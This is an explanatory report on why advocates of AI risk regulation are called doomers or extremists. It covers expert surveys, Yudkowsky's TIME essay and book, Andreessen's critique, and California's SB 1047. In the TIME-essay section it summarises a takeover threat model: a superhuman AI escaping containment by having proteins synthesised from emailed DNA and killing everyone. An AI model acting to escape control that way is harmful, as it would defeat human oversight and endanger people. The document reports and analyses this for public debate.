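# How politicians, news media and voters receive advocates of AI risk regulation, and why the advocates are called extremist

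## Who the advocates are, what they ask for, and what "extremist" can mean

Safety advocates are people and groups who campaign publicly for legal restrictions on advanced AI because of its risks. Most of them are concerned above all with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They expect this risk to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Their demands would mainly affect the few companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

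Until about 2023, the people who worried about AI risk mostly worked on it out of public view, in laboratories, universities and government offices. Since then they have held marches and hunger strikes, drafted bills and briefed legislators, and their opponents have called them doomers, alarmists, cultists and extremists. Whether those labels are fair depends on which advocates they describe and on what "extreme" means, and the people who use them rarely specify either.

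### The advocates and their opponents

Researchers supply most of the arguments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's systems, warn that machines smarter than people could escape human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, are the most pessimistic. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building such machines would kill everyone.

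Campaign groups make the case in public. PauseAI organises protests and lobbying for a halt to frontier AI development and, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, which wants nobody ever to build superintelligence, accepts more risk, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. ControlAI, based in London, mainly lobbies legislators. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of these groups draws large crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

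A few legislators have taken up the cause, most prominently the independent senator Bernie Sanders, and so have some people inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two firms of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act on human values), backed him publicly and kept his job. Some of these employees don't campaign for a law and have only said publicly how likely they think an AI disaster is, but they are called the same names.

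Accelerationists, on the other side, want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, places a "tech right" close to them. This group adds the nationalist argument that regulation would let China win. Its leading figures include David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). The network started in August 2025 with more than $100m.

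Researchers in AI ethics, of whom Timnit Gebru is the best known, also want AI companies held to account, but they think the safety advocates give the wrong reasons for it. They argue that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance.

### The demands, from mild to severe

Four demands recur, and they differ enormously in what they would cost a company.

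1. Published safety plans. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, obliges the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. They may go on building whatever they like. Anthropic endorsed the bill.
2. Outside audits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for independent third parties to take part in evaluating models, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reported.
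3. A pause. The protesters outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 wanted chief executives to promise to stop development if everyone else did so too.
4. A ban on superintelligence. A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid developers to create programs that surpass human cognition and can resist a shutdown. It would also halt "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

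In a 2023 magazine essay, Yudkowsky went further than all four, demanding a worldwide shutdown enforced by air strikes on data centres that broke the limits.

Allies do not always ask for the same policies. Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, appeared at the same Washington conference in September 2026. Sanders called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

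The word "doomer" obscures these differences. Texas Public Radio reports that other factions often use "AI Doomers" as a derisive term for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of the movement's donors fund much AI safety work. The station's list of prominent people in or near the movement includes both Yudkowsky, who wants the technology stopped everywhere, and Amodei, who runs a company that builds it and that supported the mildest proposal listed above. Bloomberg's article treated Amodei's call for outside evaluators and a slower pace as a sign that the "doomers" were prominent again. Transformer used the word even more broadly, for a "doomer" canon of writings that, in its account, inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI and also motivated the April 2026 attack on his home.

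The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. Barry Popik, who collects word histories, traces its spread to an internet message board on peak oil, the theory that world oil production would soon decline for good. By February 2005, members were using it for someone who expected the shortage to bring a recession or depression. Popik also found one rare use from 1979. Wiktionary's *doomer* gives a similar definition but adds a Malthusian catastrophe after the recession. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, wrote that many of the people called doomers "chafe at the label", but conceded that a lot of them, himself included, had an apocalyptic bent. The word later spread to pessimists about climate, population and nuclear weapons, and Wikipedia's *Doomer* now includes runaway AI among these concerns. When the word entered the AI debate, it had already been used for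 peak oil pessimists whose predicted collapse had not arrived.

### Extreme in belief, in demand or in means

"Extreme" can describe a belief, such as that AI has a high probability of causing catastrophe, a demand, such as a shutdown of the whole industry, or a method, such as lawbreaking, threats or violence. A person can be extreme in one of these ways and ordinary in the others. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, yet he works for an AI company and says that the risk from present models is low. Bannon wants heavy restrictions, but job losses and the political power of technology firms motivate him at least as much as the risk of extinction does. Michael Trazzi refused food for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, which looks drastic but is legal.

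In everyday political speech, "extremist" tends to refer to a person's methods and suggests someone the police should watch. So when a speaker uses the word to object to a belief or a demand, the audience may hear an accusation of violence that nobody has made or could support.

The case of John Sherman shows how easily the different senses of "extremist" can be confused, in this case partly because of his own wording. Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, became a campaigner after reading Yudkowsky's essay. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reported that the reason was a set of podcast clips in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that once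 people learn that companies are risking their lives, the reasonable reaction is to shut the work down. By his own account he was expressing a belief and a demand, but listeners understandably took his words as a call for arson.

Yudkowsky's line about air strikes raises a similar difficulty, because it reads like an incitement when shortened to a few words. He addressed it to governments that would enforce an agreed limit, so it is part of a demand about state policy, however alarming.

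Some people think the senses of "extremist" are connected by logic as well as by careless usage. After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer observed that a young man who sincerely believes a laboratory is about to kill everyone may see burning it down as the lesser evil. The same article gives the best reply, which is that climate campaigners have spent decades telling the public that its survival is at stake without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This seems right as far as it goes, but climate campaigners speak of harm over generations and some AI researchers speak of three years, so the comparison doesn't show how a frightened person will act on the shorter deadline.

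The charge of extremism also spreads by association, from radical advocates to moderate ones. Sociologists use "radical flank effect" for the effect, good or bad, that a movement's most radical members have on support for its moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, cites Insulate Britain as a case where the effect was good. Its road blockades were unpopular, but according to her group's research they made home insulation a public issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes on it. She told Transformer that violence can have the opposite effect and taint everyone in a movement. The policy writer Anton Leicht fears that sober AI organisations will suffer for what the public thinks of "perceived crackpot protesters".

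### How far the beliefs depart from expert opinion

Calling a belief extreme means comparing it with what others believe, and the obvious comparison is with people who work on AI. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* notes that Bengio signed it. Several AI company executives also signed, including Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The statement made it hard to argue that only cranks speak of extinction. But it gives no probability and proposes no law, so a signatory could consistently oppose every demand on the list above.

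AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. As a check, others were randomly assigned slightly different wordings, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

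Those figures are still cited, but they are out of date. AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% on the same general question, twice the 2023 figure, and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the quarter of researchers who worry least give 1% or less, while the quarter who worry most give anything from 25% to certainty, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

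Hubinger's estimate of "greater than 10%", reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), is close to the survey median but is a bolder claim. He meant extinction alone and within ten years, while the general survey question set no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment. Hinton called the same 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no time limit in the statement cited, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if no regulation or coordinated slowdown intervenes. Both figures belong in the survey's top quarter, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty is at its extreme high end.

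There are good reasons to treat the survey with caution. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and only about 10% replied, which left 1,580 usable respondents, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, since AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less. Selection can change such results considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience. Press coverage can also distort the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that presented the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could "wipe out humanity", omitting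 the half of the question about disempowerment.

In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since someone can give disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about deepfakes. Some alarming figures also concern disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual, but a financial loss above $100bn was enough to count as a catastrophe.

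AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the December 2024 answers, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, including only 9% who chose "much slower", up from 5%. Those answers predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which nearly 40% of researchers favoured slowing the most advanced systems, but the poll had only 103 respondents and deserves little weight. About half the surveyed researchers agree with an advocate who speaks of a 10% risk, but probably far fewer agree with one who wants all frontier work to stop, although no survey here asked researchers about a pause by law. The American public wants development slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News'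 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

### Five explanations of the label

People apply the labels "doomer" and "extremist" to both Amodei and Yudkowsky, whose beliefs and demands differ, so the labels must not depend only on what someone believes or demands. Observers have stated or implied five explanations for why people use them.

- The claims really are extreme. Few political causes predict the death of everyone, and fewer have a leading author who has written about bombing data centres. On this account the label should land hardest on the most drastic advocates and spare those who ask for a published plan.
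- Companies and investors pay for it. Regulation threatens their returns, and they can afford to make its supporters look unhinged. By the spring of 2026 Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75m and claimed $140m, and its stated purpose includes opposing candidates who reject its agenda.
- Party politics. The Trump administration has tied itself to American dominance in AI, and after Coxon's resignation a Defense Department post read "Americanism, not effective altruism". The party lines are untidy, however: Bannon stands with Sanders, and a former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil".
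- Newsroom habits. Reporters need short names for factions, and a quarrel between doomers and boosters is easy to write up. The Los Angeles Times used "AI doomers" as its own plain description, without quotation marks, in an article that explained the warnings seriously. No one need have paid for that or meant it unkindly.
- The advocates' ties to wealthy donors and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Critics see in such ties a small circle with an agenda, or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen speaks of "unaccountable dark money". This is properly a charge about motive, and a well-funded person may be entirely moderate, but "cult" manages to suggest both.

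More than one of these can apply at once. For example, a super PAC can more easily present a modest transparency bill as the work of fanatics if it can quote the line about air strikes.

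## The demand to "shut it all down", 2023 to 2025

The line about air strikes comes from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023. He was answering the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he had refused to sign. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it.

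### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky's case runs roughly as follows.

1. The danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people. Nobody can calculate in advance when that will happen, and a laboratory could cross the line without noticing.
2. Developers don't know how to make such a system care about people. It wouldn't need to hate anyone. It would have other uses for the atoms that people are made of.
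3. People would lose a conflict with it. Keeping it inside computers wouldn't help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that arrive by email.
4. Humanity gets one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but this failure would leave nobody to learn from it. AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.
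5. No laboratory has an adequate plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the safety research, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

He concluded that if anyone builds such a system under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He added that this does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Yudkowsky asserts much of this without arguing for it. His comparisons (a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, the 11th century fighting the 21st) show what a large gap in ability would mean, but not that there will be one. The claim that there is only one attempt probably matters most. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with failures in weaker systems showing up early enough to fix, can accept nearly everything else and still reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky also wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues" thought extinction the most likely result. That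 may be true of the people he had in mind, but the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey later that year was 5%.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He would have liked to exempt AI that worked only on biology, but was willing to drop the exemption if it complicated matters. If the United States moved first, it would have to convince China that it wasn't seeking an advantage.

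### Laughter in the briefing room

The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, asked the president's press secretary about both the letter and the essay. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records no laughter when he asked about the letter. He said a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted AI regulated and asked whether the government would do it. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

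Then Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this "does not sound good". She and others in the room laughed, and she complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She again referred to the comprehensive process. When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously, then teased him for describing the risks "in a very dramatic way". The room laughed again, and she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on.

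The laughter may not mean much, because the previous question had been about whether Biden would throw the first pitch of the baseball season, and Doocy's understatement invited it. Nobody mentioned air strikes or called Yudkowsky an extremist. But a conservative reporter and a Democratic spokeswoman both found the prediction funny on first hearing, and there is no sign that a company or a party had prompted either of them. Of the five explanations for the label, this episode best fits the simplest, that the claim sounds very strange to people who haven't heard it before.

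Journalists mostly covered the exchange as comedy. The full headline of Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* included the phrase "Robot Apocalypse", and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) also put the laughter first. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* was more sober and quoted Yudkowsky's reasoning at some length.

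The same official responded to the letter by discussing policy and laughed at the essay, all within a minute or two. The letter's famous signatories may have helped, but its demand was also much smaller and it didn't predict anyone's death, so the comparison can't show how much the signatories mattered.

### What the air-strike passage asks for

A passage near the end of the essay did the lasting damage. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run "some risk" of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

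Some summaries were less accurate than others. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* correctly reports how Yudkowsky ranked the two dangers, though the headline sounds like a smear. Futurism reported that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary", which was the outlet's own phrase. That summary is worse because it would include bombings by private citizens, which the essay never proposes.

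Yudkowsky replied on Twitter, in posts that a reader copied into *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. His main point was that critics had confused lawful force with violence. He thought writers should admit openly that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He said he had learned to do this from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein. But he argued that ordinary speakers still distinguish the police from a gunman. He thinks laws that block new housing are wrong, for example, but that a man who shot a city councillor over them would be misusing language if he said the councillor had been violent first.

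He also denied proposing nuclear strikes. He was referring to the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after losing a data centre to conventional weapons, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He thought it was safer to announce the policy in advance, because he believed that both world wars had started because it was unclear what would make other countries fight.

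The text of the essay shows that Yudkowsky did not call for private violence. (The separate claim that such writing inspires violence, whatever its author intends, became prominent after the attack on Altman's home in 2026.) His critics are right that he proposed something far outside normal diplomacy, and he conceded this. His defenders like to describe the strikes as treaty enforcement, but "a country outside the agreement" is one that never signed, and he admitted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He called the idea "extraordinary" and offered Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

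The sharpest replies came from people who shared many of his worries. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contained extracts from the essay. One commenter there objected that striking non-signatories "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism" and that talk of a treaty "with teeth" obscured that enforcement meant war. Another answered that a country which openly built biological weapons would also face pressure, even if it had not joined the convention against them. This commenter added that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and that small countries would probably give in.

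That answer works better for small countries than for large ones. A commenter cited the strike on Osirak and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, neither of which led to a wider war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia. China is the hard case. One self-described worrier about AI called bombing Chinese data centres "suicidal", and thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts it below 20%.

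The probability of doom matters a lot, but I don't think it alone decides whether to strike a data centre. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors and extinction by definition would not, so a person could accept some risk of war even if they put the probability of doom well below 99%. But the strike would also have to work. If the target country retaliated and then rebuilt its data centre underground, most of the risk from AI would remain after the war.

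Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He wrote on Twitter that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and now expected everyone to die. He has kept the structure of the proposal. In a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes a draft treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he again acknowledges that this involves force.

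Forum members also argued about whether the essay would discredit everyone else who worried about AI. One feared that the field would lose credibility with people who wanted AI to be both safe and useful. Another thought this worry was out of date, because so many well-known people were discussing the risks that readers would no longer lump them all together. Ten weeks later, Andreessen did lump them together.

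### Andreessen's case against the "cult"

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that Andreessen wrote his 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Most of the essay is a hopeful account of what AI could do for tutoring, medicine, science and wages, but it was his attack on the people who want to restrict AI that shaped the later debate.

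He makes three arguments there about AI and its dangers.

- Fear of new technology has a poor record. Electric lighting, cars and the internet all set off moral panics. He concedes that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, and that many technologies have led to bad outcomes.
- The idea that AI will decide to kill people is a "category error". Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, while AI is code that people own and control. It has no goals because it isn't alive, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will.
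- The prediction of doom is unscientific. He asks what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

Andreessen's toaster argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky's, which never required AI to be alive or conscious. Stockfish, a chess program Yudkowsky uses as a comparison, isn't alive either, and it beats every human player. They disagree about whether people will stay in control of far more capable programs, and Andreessen only asserts that people control them. His question about falsification is much better, because Yudkowsky himself wrote that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate them in advance. That leaves legislators unable to tell whether the danger is close. However, predictions of a one-off disaster are hard to test beforehand, as is Andreessen's assurance that it can't happen.

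Andreessen borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined it in the 1980s for the alliance behind bans on alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the bans because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers profited from them by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen says the Baptists of AI are sincere believers in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He writes that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers meant it to curb the largest American banks, but those banks grew even larger after it passed.

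This is a serious argument against some laws, and it can be true whether or not AI is dangerous. For example, OpenAI could afford an expensive licence more easily than a new competitor could. But the argument doesn't fit Yudkowsky's demand well, because a company can't profit from a cartel in a product that nobody is allowed to make. Andreessen also says that "AI safety experts" and "AI ethicists" are "paid to be doomers" and that listeners should treat their statements accordingly. The same caution applies to him, because as an investor in AI he has more money at stake than most of them do.

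Andreessen's charge that the advocates are a cult concerns only their motives and character. He says he would not normally question people's motives but will do so here, because the advocates, whom he calls "Baptists", hold such an extreme position and are "already calling for physical violence". In his account, some are AI developers who exaggerate the danger to sound important, some are paid, and the rest belong to a California cult of the kind that sometimes ends in killing. He compares their beliefs with millenarianism, the expectation that a catastrophe will sweep away the present world and a purified one will follow. He writes that they are "extremely extreme" because they have worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they have special knowledge.

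The resemblance to a cult is real, since Yudkowsky predicts the end of the world and a small group of people in and around Berkeley took up the idea long before most others did. But it doesn't show whether the prediction is true, and Andreessen makes the comparison by misreporting the demand. He lists "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the events his opponents think necessary, two months after Yudkowsky had publicly rejected that reading. He also treats air strikes as the natural end of the whole movement's programme. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that Yudkowsky was "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that calling people a cult didn't answer whether AI would kill anyone, though Jacobs himself sees no plausible way that it could.

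Andreessen applies "doomer" to people who fear extinction, to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and to "automation-kills-jobs doomers". These groups all want to restrict AI, or at least have a reason to. Extreme belief alone doesn't explain the label, because he also uses it for economists who worry about employment.

The essay's argument about Baptists and bootleggers also remained in use after the panic that prompted the essay had passed. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z repeats the argument, now calling the two groups "idealists and opportunists", and gives it as the reason the firm built its own political programme.

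### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its argument and demand are close to those of the TIME essay, but the book is longer and adds parables and an invented story about an AI that escapes and wipes out humanity. They want an international treaty that would bar anyone from holding more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, and they still accept military force against a country that refuses to stop. The book became a bestseller, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke recommended it on the cover.

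Reviewers disagreed about the book. David Shariatmadari reviewed it favourably in the Guardian. He praised its clear writing and, though he found its conclusions hard to accept, thought sensible readers should consider them. Jacob Aron of New Scientist also found the book readable but thought its central argument was fatally flawed. He wanted people to spend their energy on established problems such as climate change.

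Adam Becker, in the Atlantic, was harsher on both counts. He called the prose rambling and condescending, and said Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case that superintelligence was coming or even that the idea was coherent. He thought stories of all-powerful machines helped the companies selling AI. But he said they were sincere and wrong. That is a fairer charge than Andreessen's and, if true, just as damaging.

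The novelist and essayist Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, objected mainly to the book's style and compared the book to a Scientology manual, repeating the cult charge. Steven Levy of Wired objected to the demand for a shutdown. He doubted that AI would kill everyone and found the book's remedies more far-fetched than the disaster they were meant to prevent.

Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, is probably the most useful critical review, because she takes the risk seriously and still finds a gap in the book's argument. She argues that it depends on AI jumping quickly from a level that people can study safely to one that they can't, and that the book doesn't do enough to show this will happen. If progress is gradual, researchers may get many attempts. The TIME essay had the same weakness two and a half years earlier.

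These reviewers found the book extreme without a lobbyist's influence, and most gave reasons that a reader could check. Their reviews were mixed, but they addressed the argument, which hadn't come up at all in the briefing room in 2023. By 2025 many more people had used a chatbot and heard Hinton's warnings, which may explain the change as much as the book does.

### A ban with signatories from left and right

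On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed. So did Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

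The statement's central demand is nearly as drastic as the book's. A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe could last for decades, and it would stop the leading companies from building what several of them say they want to build. But the statement is narrower than the demand in TIME, since it would not restrict less capable AI. It also does not mention chips, treaties or air strikes, and gives no estimate of how likely extinction is.

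The signatories changed the news coverage. The Associated Press put Harry and Meghan in its headline, and reporters emphasized how unusual it was to see Bannon and Rice on the same list. Such a varied group is hard to describe as a Berkeley cult or to associate with one party.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until that summer, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He argued that it didn't define superintelligence well enough for a law or explain how scientists could establish that a system was safe if nobody was allowed to build one. These are fair questions about the proposal. The signatories had avoided the trouble that Yudkowsky's frankness caused him because they left out enforcement, but a government would have to supply that part. If a large country refused to join, the signatories would face the choice that Yudkowsky had described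 in TIME.

The broad list of signatories probably helped a similar demand get a better reception. It is hard to be more certain because the October statement also differed from the essay in length and tone, did not mention force, and came after two and a half years of public argument. The wider movement did not gain the same respectability. Senior figures in the Trump administration kept calling safety advocates "doomers", including those who wanted far less than a ban.

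## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a milder proposal, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. It would have applied to very few companies and let them keep building AI models. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight over the bill reminded him of the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he had not realized "how toxic the division is".

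Wiener, who won election to Congress in November 2026, was an odd person to cast as an enemy of technology. Piper (2024) wrote that his record on housing and public safety had made him one of the industry's favourite legislators. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), which supports the bill, quotes a Politico profile calling him "a business-friendly moderate, by San Francisco standards".

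### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered an AI model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100m. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on extra data) took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10m. Lovely noted in The American Prospect that $100m was more than the estimated training cost of any known model, so the bill targeted the next generation.

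Developers of covered models would have had these duties:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan, with a redacted copy for the public.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
- From 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

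"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500m of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

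If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $100m in training computing costs, the maximum penalty would be $10m for a first violation and $30m for a later one.

SB 1047 sits at the second step, outside audits, on the scale that runs from published safety plans to a ban on superintelligence, though liability and the bar on unreasonably risky releases made it somewhat stricter than audits alone. It contained no pause. Developers would have designed their own safety plans and would not have needed a licence to train or release anything, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations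 of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care under negligence law, so the bill largely spelled out what that meant for the biggest models.

### The campaign against it

The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and opponents outside the legislature quickly organised. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and more than 130 founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

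Google and Meta also opposed the bill publicly, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether it would end the Californian technology industry. OpenAI opposed it in August, arguing that the federal government should handle serious AI risks because they were a matter of national security.

Researchers disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that it would harm open-source AI, and academics at Caltech and the University of California signed letters criticizing it. Lovely points out that a16z had recently invested in Li's start-up, which Fortune did not mention. The investment is a reason to read her argument carefully, but it doesn't rebut it.

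On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, announced her opposition the next day. She later told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", and denied that she was trying to hurt Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a group that co-sponsored the bill, answered the members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi found it surprising that a Congress gridlocked over AI would obstruct a state that was acting.

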